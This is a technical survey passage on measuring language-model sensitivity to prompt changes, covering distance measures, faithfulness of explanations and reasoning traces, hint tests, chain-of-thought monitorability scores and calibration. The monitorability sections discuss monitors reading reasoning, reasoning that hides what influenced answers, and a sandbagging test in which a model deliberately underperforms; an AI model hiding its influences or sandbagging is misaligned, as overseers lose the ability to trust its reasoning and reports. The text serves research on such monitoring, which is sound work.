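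Neither version can detect a reason that duplicates another. If the question already contains enough evidence for a confident answer, inserting a second, equally good reason barely changes the probabilities. An explanation that cites the new reason then counts as mentioning an irrelevant word, whichever distance is used.

### KL and concepts that move rare answers

Matton and colleagues test concepts, such as an applicant's gender or a patient's vital signs, instead of single words. Another model rewrites the question to remove a concept or change its value. The concept's effect is the KL divergence between the new and original answer distributions, averaged over the rewrites. They also measure how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its concepts, between the effect and how often the concept is cited.

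They used 30 ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions, with 50 responses to each version of a question. These are the average scores:

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The older GPT-3.5 scored highest on both sets, but with large uncertainty. On the social-bias questions, the 90% intervals were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. Matton and colleagues also warn that GPT-3.5's failures may be more harmful, since its explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the influence of safety training.

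One question described a rich man checking the oven temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was incompetent. All three models almost always answered "Undetermined". When the rewrite left out how wealthy the men were, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. The effect of wealth was 0.64 nats, compared with 0.03 for each of the other two concepts. GPT-4o's explanations never cited wealth and always cited what the men were doing, and its faithfulness score on this question was −0.34.

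With KL, the size of such an effect depends heavily on how rare the answer was initially. Suppose a single rewrite has a KL of 0.64 nats and moves probability from "Undetermined" to the man asking for help. TV is 0.25 if his probability started at 1%, but only 0.15 if it started at 0.1%. Fifty responses are too few to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, so the estimate relies on the statistical model that Matton and colleagues use to pool their samples.

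Using TV would probably not change the conclusion for GPT-4o on this question. "Undetermined" was nearly certain, so every concept could only have moved probability to rare answers, and the other two concepts had about a twentieth of the largest KL. Differences in scale between questions don't matter much either, because Matton and colleagues standardize the effects within each question. The choice of distance matters when some concepts in a question move common answers and others move rare ones.

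Suppose a model originally gives two applicants 49% each and "Undetermined" 2%.

| Concept | Probability moved by changing it | TV | KL, changed prompt first | Cited in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 20 points from A to B | 0.20 | 0.084 | always |
| Gender | 10 points from A to "Undetermined" | 0.10 | 0.126 | never |
| Location | none | 0 | 0 | never |

The correlation between concepts' effects and their citations in explanations is 0.87 when effects are measured with total variation (TV) and 0.19 with Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). The explanations cite the concept with the largest effect under TV but omit the one with the largest effect under KL. KL suits a study of refusals, because "Undetermined" becomes six times as likely when gender changes, but it exaggerates the role of gender in a study of which concept most often changes the answer.

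### Hints in reasoning traces

Researchers also test whether the reasoning a model writes before answering shows what influenced the answer. In a hint test, they add a suggestion such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint should appear in its reasoning as one of the influences.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small open models with greedy decoding. They always hinted at an answer the model had not chosen, and scored only the cases in which the model switched to that answer. For every model, dataset and type of hint, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of those cases.

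They argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they drew many responses to each question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor's hint was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because mentioning the hint in about 13% of responses to every question would give the same figure. A user who reads only one response would usually not see the hint mentioned.

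They also replaced the reasoning with three dots to check whether it affected the answer. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that the hint test had marked unfaithful. This check also relies on label flips, so if the reasoning raises the probability of the hinted answer from 60% to 95%, removing it leaves the same answer on top and the check records no effect.

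Hint tests also differ in which flips they count. *CRoS* (2026) hints at wrong answers and counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) hints at the right answer on problems the model got wrong, and samples responses at a temperature of 0.7. The paper points out that a sampled flip is only an observed difference between two responses, so the hint may not have caused it. The flip count therefore has a noise floor, like any count of changed answers under sampling.

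The method for detecting mentions can matter as much as the choice of flips. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often reasoning acknowledged hints about the user's opinion. The rate was 97.3% with a pipeline based on text patterns, the highest of five hint types, but 53.9% with Claude Sonnet as the judge, the second lowest.

### Monitorability scores

Monitorability is the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to infer something about a model's behavior from its reasoning. OpenAI researchers developed a widely used score for it, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released the code and most of the datasets. For hints, the score uses a signed change in probability instead of a flip. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the hinted answer with the hint and $p_0$ its probability without. The total effect is $p_1-p_0$, and

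$$R = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused. If the hint raises the answer from 30% to 50%, at least 20 of every 50 hinted answers depend on it, so $R$ is 0.4. The monitor reads the reasoning behind the hinted answers and flags those that show the hint's influence. If it flags a share $s$ of them, its sensitivity is $s/R$, capped at 1.

The full score, g-mean², multiplies this sensitivity by the geometric mean of two specificities, the rates at which the monitor correctly does not flag a response. One is measured on responses to the hinted prompt that did not give the hinted answer, and the other on responses to the prompt without the hint. Both lower the score when the monitor flags responses it should not, much as the CCT penalizes irrelevant mentions.

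Some later scores omit negatives, the cases counted as showing no influence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that these cases are unreliable because a hint may have influenced a response even if the response doesn't give the target answer. They acknowledge that without negatives a model could get a perfect score by calling everything in the prompt influential, which is also the loophole in the original Counterfactual Test.

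### When a hint leaves the top answer unchanged

Flips and signed changes pick out different hints. Suppose a question has two answers.

| Hinted answer without the hint | With the hint | Greedy flip to the hint | Total effect | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | no | +40 points | 0.89 |
| 60% | 95% | no | +35 points | 0.37 |
| 49% | 51% | yes | +2 points | 0.04 |
| 40% | 10% | no | −30 points | undefined |

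A hint test that uses greedy decoding includes only the hint that moved the answer's probability by two points. It excludes the rise from 5% to 45%, even though a user who samples responses would get the hinted answer nearly half the time, almost always because of the hint. It also excludes the rise from 60% to 95%, because that answer was already the most likely one.

The signed change detects both of those rises. Bürger and colleagues ignore effects of 8 points or less, partly because a tiny effect may have changed the answer only because the choice was already close. Their threshold would exclude the flip from 49% to 51%. But any score based on positive effects misses the hint that lowered the probability of its suggested answer from 40% to 10%. A model that moves away from the suggestion because it distrusts the user has still reacted to the hint, and TV would be 0.30.

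In their medical experiment, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions based on a patient's records. They removed one attribute at a time and generated 1,000 responses to each version to estimate the probability of the correct diagnosis. The signed changes in this probability showed that, on the cases that passed their threshold, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, yet the reasoning almost never presented it as a factor. A flip test would have included only the cases in which removing the patient's sex changed the most probable diagnosis.

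*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers an unsigned alternative. It changes the value of a hint either in the prompt or in the model's reasoning, and compares the resulting KL shifts in the answer distribution:

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reasoning}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reasoning}}+\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}$$

A negative value means that the answer depends more on the hint in the prompt than on the discussion of the hint in the reasoning. In arithmetic problems with hints, ordinary reinforcement learning made the value increasingly negative. This measure doesn't require the answer to change and also covers hints that the model resists, but it doesn't show whether the answer moved toward the hint.

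### Small samples hide small effects

In principle a signed change detects any rise in probability, but researchers have to estimate it from samples. Guan and colleagues use 30 responses with the hint and 30 without. They originally kept every question with a positive estimated effect, but found that this included many questions on which the hint had no effect. As a result, monitorability on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, seemed to fall during one training run. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the score was measuring noise.

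They now use 18 of each 30 responses to decide whether a question qualifies and the other 12 to compute its score. A question qualifies only if its estimated effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same two-stage procedure.

This filter is strict. If the hinted answer never appears without the hint, it has to appear in at least 4 of 18 responses with it. If it appears about half the time without the hint, it has to appear at least six more times out of 18 with it, a rise of 33 percentage points. A hint that reliably raises an answer from 45% to 60% would usually fail the filter, even though it changes the greedy answer. With 1,000 responses per version, Bürger and colleagues can study much smaller effects, but their experiments took about 5,000 GPU hours.

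In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) generate four responses to each version of a question and average over the questions with a positive estimated effect. If a hint has no effect and the answer it suggests appears in half of responses, the estimate is positive by chance on 36% of questions. Their main comparison includes only questions with a positive estimated effect at all three model settings, which lowers that rate to about 5%.

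### Which answers did the hint cause?

Even a precise total effect can't identify the individual responses that the hint changed. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show why this matters for the sensitivity $s/R$. They define causal recall as the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags, and prove that

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s+R-1}{R}\right) \leq \text{causal recall} \leq \min\left(1,\ \frac{s}{R}\right)$$

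The usual sensitivity is the upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. When the hint raises an answer from 30% to 50%, a monitor that flags 20 of 50 hinted answers has a sensitivity of 1. Those 20 might be exactly the answers that the hint caused, but they might also all be answers the model would have given anyway, so the lower limit is 0. The two limits are equal only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, or if the monitor flags all or none of the hinted answers.

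This gap can reverse a finding. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to describe how hints affected its reasoning. On one set of logic problems, its score rose by 12.45 points when based on the upper limit but fell by 6.22 when based on the lower limit. But across all tasks, both scores usually improved.

### Studies that use more than one criterion

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, come closest to using flips and signed changes together. They define a model as relying on a hint when its greedily decoded answer flips to the hinted one. They also report the total effect over each dataset, which is the share of questions that flip toward the hint minus the share that flip away from it, so opposite flips can cancel.

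Ferreira and colleagues hinted at the correct answer, so accuracy is also the rate at which models gave the hinted answer. On grade-school math problems, the hint lowered the accuracy of CODI, a small model that reasons in internal vectors instead of text, from 55.5% to 30.7%. This is a net change, so the hint may still have flipped some answers toward the correct one. To get models that clearly relied on hints, the researchers trained them further, then tested how well monitors could predict the flips. They did not test whether monitors are better or worse at detecting a rise in the hinted answer's probability that stops short of a flip.

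In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to reason more briefly and applied two quite different measures to them. To measure faithfulness, they checked how much the reasoning on one question helped other models predict the answer to a similar question. This fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Monitorability, measured by g-mean² on hints and other biasing cues, mostly held up.

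Much of the fall in faithfulness came from less consistent answers. If a model answers A 60% of the time, nobody can predict its sampled answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however good its explanation. On one set of diabetes records, Olmo 3 7B's consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The main risk factor in its reasoning was still glucose, but its answers no longer varied reliably with glucose. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in reasoning length. Predicting the model's answer probabilities instead of a single sampled answer would remove this limit and help distinguish poor explanations from uncertain answers.

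## How is sensitivity related to calibration?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

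$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$. A perturbation can raise or lower this error. Miscalibration can also distort a model's measured sensitivity, because most distances depend on how confident the model was before the perturbation.

### Confidence can change without a flip

In the earlier comparison of three models, rewording lowered Model Z's confidence from 95% to 55% on every question, but its flip rate was zero. If 95% of its answers were right, the rewording raised ECE from 0 to 0.40, and if 55% were right, it lowered ECE from 0.40 to 0. Mean TV is 0.40 in both cases, so it detects the change but doesn't show whether calibration got better or worse.

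ECE can also change a lot when the probabilities barely change. Suppose confidence is 0.69 on every answer and half the answers are right, so ECE is 0.19. A perturbation then raises confidence to 0.71 on the right answers only, which puts them in the next bin. ECE becomes 0.49, although mean TV is only 0.01. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a smoothed version of ECE instead of one with fixed bins.

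### Experiments with changed prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, so no answer could flip. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and measured it twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. That prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

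| Average over 20 combinations | Bare question | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

AUROC is the probability that a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so the rise shows that the prompt changed which answers the models were more confident in.

Average ECE hardly changed because increases and decreases canceled, but within a single combination it changed by 0.287 on average. Confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. Average ECE alone would not have shown this change from underconfidence to overconfidence. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where accuracy was below 50%.

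The model's confidence after the bare question may be low partly because it might have phrased the same answer differently. When Kim and Kang replaced the bare question with an instruction to give only a short guess, the average change in ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.113. Their results depended much less on how they computed ECE. Switching between binned, smoothed and other estimators changed their comparison of confidence measures by at most 0.027.

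Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects, but stable confidence can still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with ten versions of an instruction to give just the answer. Among versions that led to equivalent answers, confidence based on token probabilities had an average standard deviation of 0.06 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.05 on PopQA, which covers less well-known facts. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 on SciQ but 0.39 on PopQA.

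*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that adding the markers that format a conversation to the prompts of six instruction-tuned models raised accuracy by 1.1 points and ECE by 2.7 points. Instruction tuning, which changes the weights, had raised ECE by 13.1 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the task instruction away from the text to be classified lowered the accuracy of five models by 6 to 47 points on two sets of short texts. A calibrated model would stay calibrated only if its confidence fell by as much as its accuracy.

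*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared five prompt styles on questions about cause and effect, and none consistently gave the best calibration across models and datasets. Asking one model to reason step by step brought its stated confidence closer to its overall accuracy on three datasets (lower ECE), but didn't consistently make that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones (higher AUROC). By contrast, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found little change from rewording prompts that asked models to judge confidence levels on a climate dataset.

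Some changes to a prompt should alter a model's confidence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared models' estimates with known reference probabilities. Removing relevant evidence increased the JS between the two by 0.173 and 0.200 in two comparisons, which shows that the estimates had used the evidence. Paraphrasing mostly left the estimates stable, but reordering the evidence changed them when it should not have.

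### Does lower sensitivity improve calibration?

If a model's confidence depends on how a question is phrased, averaging over several phrasings might make that confidence more reliable. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping from Meaning* by sampling six answers per question from GPT-3.5 and measuring uncertainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, AUROC was 79.0% when all six answers came from one phrasing and 84.9% when each came from a different one. With 12 answers, spreading them over six phrasings raised AUROC from 79.2% to 83.6% for the chat version of Llama 2. The base version, which was less sensitive to phrasing, improved only from 87.5% to 88.1%.

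Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Halving every confidence score would leave AUROC the same but could greatly change ECE. Their results do suggest that sensitivity to phrasing makes confidence less useful for spotting wrong answers.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used training to reduce sensitivity in guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to give paraphrases similar scores, and the average flip rate fell for all six. ECE fell for four of them, for example from 0.26 to 0.18 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. But it rose from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger Granite Guardian model and from 0.047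 to 0.089 for the smaller one. ECE can rise because the training rewarded similar scores for paraphrases, and a model can give similar scores that are all overconfident.

Training for calibration can also reduce sensitivity. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce numbers that follow a distribution described in the prompt. It then tested the original and fine-tuned models on four versions of the prompt, including one that began with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. For every model, the worst result after fine-tuning was better than the best result before it, and results varied less across the four prompts. Part of the reduction in variation reflects smaller errors overall.

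### How overconfidence distorts sensitivity

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number $T$ chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. For an overconfident model, $T$ is above 1. Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the sampling temperature, and it changes most distances between the output distributions for different prompts.

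Suppose a perturbation changes the logits of two answers from (2, 0) to (1, 0).

| Temperature | Probability of the first answer | TV | KL, original prompt first | JS | Label flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% to 88.1% | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 1 | 88.1% to 73.1% | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 2 | 73.1% to 62.2% | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0 |

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so it can't create or remove a flip in the top answer. It does change the probabilities, however. A higher temperature shrinks the shift in the logits, which reduces TV, but it also brings the probabilities closer to 50%, where a given shift moves more probability. TV is therefore largest near the middle of this range. KL and JS give more weight to the ratio between small probabilities, so in this example they keep rising as the temperature falls to 0.5.

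Now suppose that one model is calibrated and a second always has logits twice as large, which makes it overconfident. The two models choose the same answers, so they have the same flip rate. But when the calibrated model's logits move from (2, 0) to (1, 0), TV is 0.150 for that model and 0.101 for the overconfident one. The order reverses on a close call, where the calibrated model's logits move from (0.2, 0) to (−0.2, 0). TV is then 0.10 for the calibrated model and 0.20 for the overconfident one. Which model looks more sensitive under TV therefore depends on how many questions are close calls.

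Whether to correct for this depends on the question. A study of what users experience should use the overconfident model's actual probabilities, because users' answers are sampled from them. A researcher who wants to know which model's preferences depend more on wording can first calibrate both models by temperature scaling. The researcher should fit each model's temperature on the original prompts and use the same temperature for the changed prompts. Fitting a separate temperature for each prompt could completely remove the measured effect of a perturbation that halves every logit, like the one in the table.

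The rule about flips assumes that the answer with the highest logit is chosen, which isn't always true. If a guard model blocks every response with a safety score below 0.8, scores of 0.85 and 0.75 for two paraphrases lead to different decisions. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 0.70 and 0.63, and the guard model blocks both. Temperature can also change the top label if the researcher adds up the probabilities of several spellings of the same label. Two spellings at 0.25 each add up to more than another label at 0.40 when $T=1$, but to less when $T=0.5$.

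Another problem with sorting flips by confidence is that temperature scaling moves responses between groups. Pinneri and Louizos reported separate flip rates for responses with scores near 0, near 1 and in between (25% to 75%). After temperature scaling, the flip rate in the middle group of a ShieldGemma model fell from 50% to 3%, although no label had changed. The temperature of 5 that they used for this model moves every score between 0.4% and 99.6% into the middle group, which therefore gained many responses that were never close to flipping.

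Averages can be less affected by temperature than single questions. In Felicio's experiments, which changed models' weights rather than their inputs, the median ratio of flip rate to mean TV was 1.01 at a temperature of 0.25, 1.07 at 1 and 1.11 at 2. The flips were the same at every temperature, so only TV could change the ratio. As the temperature approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the top token, so TV approaches 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, which explains why the ratio is near 1 at low temperatures. At a temperature of 2, the ratio for individual combinations of model and text ranged from 0.82 to 1.63, so the medians don't guarantee much about any one model.

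### Matching the distance to the calibration score

ECE can also be zero when the confidence scores give no information about which answers are right. Xia and colleagues showed this by simulating questions of varying difficulty on which half the answers were right. A method that assigned 50% confidence to every answer had an ECE of zero. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. It is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimize the expected penalty.

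Each strictly proper rule implies a distance, which is the extra penalty someone should expect for predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. The log score charges $-\ln q(y)$ when outcome $y$ occurs, so the expected extra penalty is

$$\sum_y p(y)\big[-\ln q(y) + \ln p(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others. Its expected penalty is $1 - 2\sum_y p(y)q(y) + \sum_y q(y)^2$. Subtracting the penalty for predicting $p$ leaves

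$$\sum_y \big(p(y)-q(y)\big)^2$$

which is the squared Euclidean distance. Xia and colleagues use a common version that scores only the probability of being correct, which halves this distance when there are two outcomes.

A study that uses the log score for calibration therefore has a reason to measure sensitivity by KL, with the original prompt's distribution as the first argument if it is treated as the reference. Likewise, a study that uses the Brier score has a reason to use squared Euclidean distance. On two-answer questions, that distance is $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, so it ranks perturbations exactly as TV does. With many outputs, the two can differ widely. In the earlier example of a move between two even spreads over 1,000 tokens each, TV is 1 but the squared distance is only 0.002.

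The two rules disagree most about rare outcomes. In the earlier example, KL with the changed prompt first was about 180 times larger when file deletions rose from 0.01% to 1% than when the harmless answer rose from 50% to 51%. The squared distance was about 0.0002 for both changes.

No proper scoring rule yields TV as its distance. The natural candidate, a penalty equal to the absolute error, rewards exaggeration. If the chance of rain is 60%, a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by saying 100%. Accuracy is a proper rule but not a strictly proper one, because every prediction that ranks the most likely answer first has the same expected accuracy. The distance it implies is zero unless the top answer changes, in which case it is the difference between the original probabilities of the old and new top answers (0.48 in the nursing question).

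These distances equal how much the score worsens only if the original distribution was correct. If it was overconfident, a perturbation could produce a large KL divergence and still improve the log score. When the correct answers are known, a study can report the change in the score alongside the distance.

### Calibration to human disagreement

Many questions have no single correct answer, and a model's probabilities might then instead match the shares of people who give each answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that measuring calibration against the majority answer doesn't work in such cases. Suppose 60% of people choose one label and 40% another on every question, and a model reproduces those shares. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it has 100% accuracy at 60% confidence and an ECE of 0.40. If it instead gave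 the majority label 100%, its ECE would be 0.

Baan and colleagues instead compare the model with people on each question, using TV to compare the shares of each label. Nicole Meister and colleagues later used TV to compare models with the opinions of different groups. For survey answers, Esin Durmus and colleagues used JS, while Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used Wasserstein distance because many of the answers have an order, like the film ratings earlier.

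Later studies often choose the distance by the type of question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and TV for unordered ones, which amounts to changing only the ground metric. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers, and the square root of JS for the rest. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two with equal weight. This average is hard to interpret because an improvement in one distance can hide a worsening in the other.

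The order of the answers matters most when a model avoids taking sides. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey question about religion on which 37% of middle-aged American men chose 10, the top of the scale, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. If people are split evenly between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 and a model that divides its answers evenly between 2 and 4 both have a TV of 1. The Wasserstein distance is 2 points for the first model and 1 point for the second, which at least reproduces the division. However, a model that always answers 5 has the same Wasserstein distance as the one that always answers 3, although its TV is only 0.5.

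In some studies the choice of distance hardly matters. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared models with human annotators and found almost the same order with TV and JS. On the detailed labels, the TV between a group of models and humans was 0.49, close to the 0.45 between two groups of humans. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its average JS from people's answers by 24% and its Wasserstein distance by 20%.

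Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found a case in which the distance changes the conclusion. They had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 economic survey questions, each with four options, as members of the public or of six demographic groups. Another model sorted the free-text responses into the four options. The averages for the largest pair were as follows:

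| Source of answers | TV from people's answers | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base model did no better by TV than giving every option the same probability, but it did clearly better by Wasserstein distance because its errors tended to fall on options next to the right ones. Across all three base models and seven conditions, the base models beat equal probabilities in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but only 11 by TV. They beat their post-trained versions by both measures.

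Grief-Albert and colleagues also compared sensitivity with human data. For each pair of demographic groups, they measured the TV between the model's answers for the two groups and the TV between the groups' real answers. Changing the group in the prompt moved the base models' answers about 70% as far as the human groups differed, which is too little, and the post-trained models' answers about twice as far, which is too much. The target here is the difference between the human groups, whereas in a study of paraphrases less movement would be better.

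## What can be measured when the model's probabilities are hidden?

Researchers can run a model with public weights and compute its next-token probabilities directly. Many commercial models run only on their providers' servers, and researchers reach them through an API, which lets programs send prompts and receive responses. Some APIs return log probabilities for the most probable tokens. Others return only text, so researchers have to estimate the output distribution from repeated responses to the same prompt.

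### Which APIs return log-probs?

As of late 2026, the three best-known providers return log-probs as follows:

| Models | Log-probs | Top tokens per position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning turned off | up to 20 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | no | none |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | up to 20 |
| Google's Gemini 3.X models | no | none |
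| Anthropic's Claude models | no | none |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can include log-prob settings in a request only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so requests to them can't include those settings.

Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request between 1 and 20 top tokens at each position. But J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply on Google's developer forum said the omission was intended for all 3.X models.

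Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models. The Chinese version of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-prob field as always empty. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. A script that requests log-probs may therefore run without an error but receive none.

Smaller providers differ in whether they return log-probs and for how many tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers. They counted each model at each provider as one endpoint, and 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probs. Fireworks and Azure returned them for five tokens per position, xAI for eight and the rest for 20. Many of these endpoints served models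 with public weights, such as Llama and Qwen, which a researcher with enough hardware could run directly.

Teacher forcing may be unavailable even where log-probs are provided. It needs log-probs for a text the researcher supplies, whereas OpenAI and Google describe them for the tokens a model generates. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) points out that a researcher can instead estimate each next-token distribution by repeatedly sampling a continuation of the preceding text. For testing whether a given model had written a text, the paper found that 1,000 samples worked nearly as well as exact probabilities in most settings. If every position needs 1,000 samples, scoring a 100-token response under one prompt takes 100,000 requests.

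### Working with the top few tokens

When an API returns only the top tokens, a researcher can keep those tokens separate and pool all the others into one output called "other". Grouping outputs never increases TV or JS, so the pooled distance is either exact or too small. In Felicio's comparisons of models with altered weights, which kept 64 tokens, TV over the full vocabulary was larger by a median of only 0.1%.

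For TV, we can also limit how much pooling hides. Let $a$ be the total probability of the pooled tokens under the original prompt and $b$ their total under the changed prompt. After pooling, these tokens contribute $|a-b|/2$ to TV. If the two prompts put their probability on entirely different tokens within the pool, the true contribution is $(a+b)/2$. The difference is the smaller of $a$ and $b$, so

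$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{pooled}} \leq \mathrm{TV} \leq \mathrm{TV}_{\text{pooled}} + \min(a,b)$$

If the separate tokens cover 97% of the probability under one prompt and 92% under the other, pooling hides at most 0.03.

Felicio could look up the changed model's probability for each of the original model's 64 top tokens. An API instead returns a separate list of top tokens for each prompt, and some tokens will be on only one list. Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 10% after a perturbation but isn't among the original prompt's top 20 tokens, the last of which has a probability of 0.2%. The original probability of "Sorry" was then at most 0.2%, so TV must be at least 0.098. Moving "Sorry" into the pool could hide this rise if other pooled tokens lost as much probability as it gained. Chauvin and colleagues give a missing token the smallest log-prob in the list, which is the highest value it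 could have had.

### Log-probs after a chain of reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can reach different answers in different responses. Its probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is an average over every chain of reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

Log-probs at the answer token give only $p(y\mid x,r)$, the probability of the answer given the one reasoning chain $r$ that the model wrote. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) avoids using log-probs after reasoning for this reason.

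Suppose 70% of a model's chains lead to answer A and 30% to answer B, and after each chain the model is 99% certain of its conclusion. A's overall probability is 0.70. If a perturbation changes the split to 50/50, A's probability falls to 0.50. TV is 0.20, but the log-probs after any single chain still give that chain's conclusion a probability of 99%.

The researcher therefore has to sample many chains, even from a model that returns log-probs. Bürger and colleagues do this when their models reason, and read the probabilities from the answer token when the models don't. If log-probs for the answer are available after each chain, averaging the corresponding probabilities is slightly more precise than counting answers. In the example above, it lowers the variance of the estimate by 5%, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which chain the model will write.

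### Noise floors for sampled answers

Two batches of sampled answers usually differ even if they come from the same prompt. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the first with probability $p$, the share of responses giving the first answer in a batch of $n$ has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The difference between two such batches' shares therefore has a mean of zero and a variance of $2p(1-p)/n$.

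TV is the absolute value of that difference. For a normally distributed quantity with a mean of zero, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation. The noise floor is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

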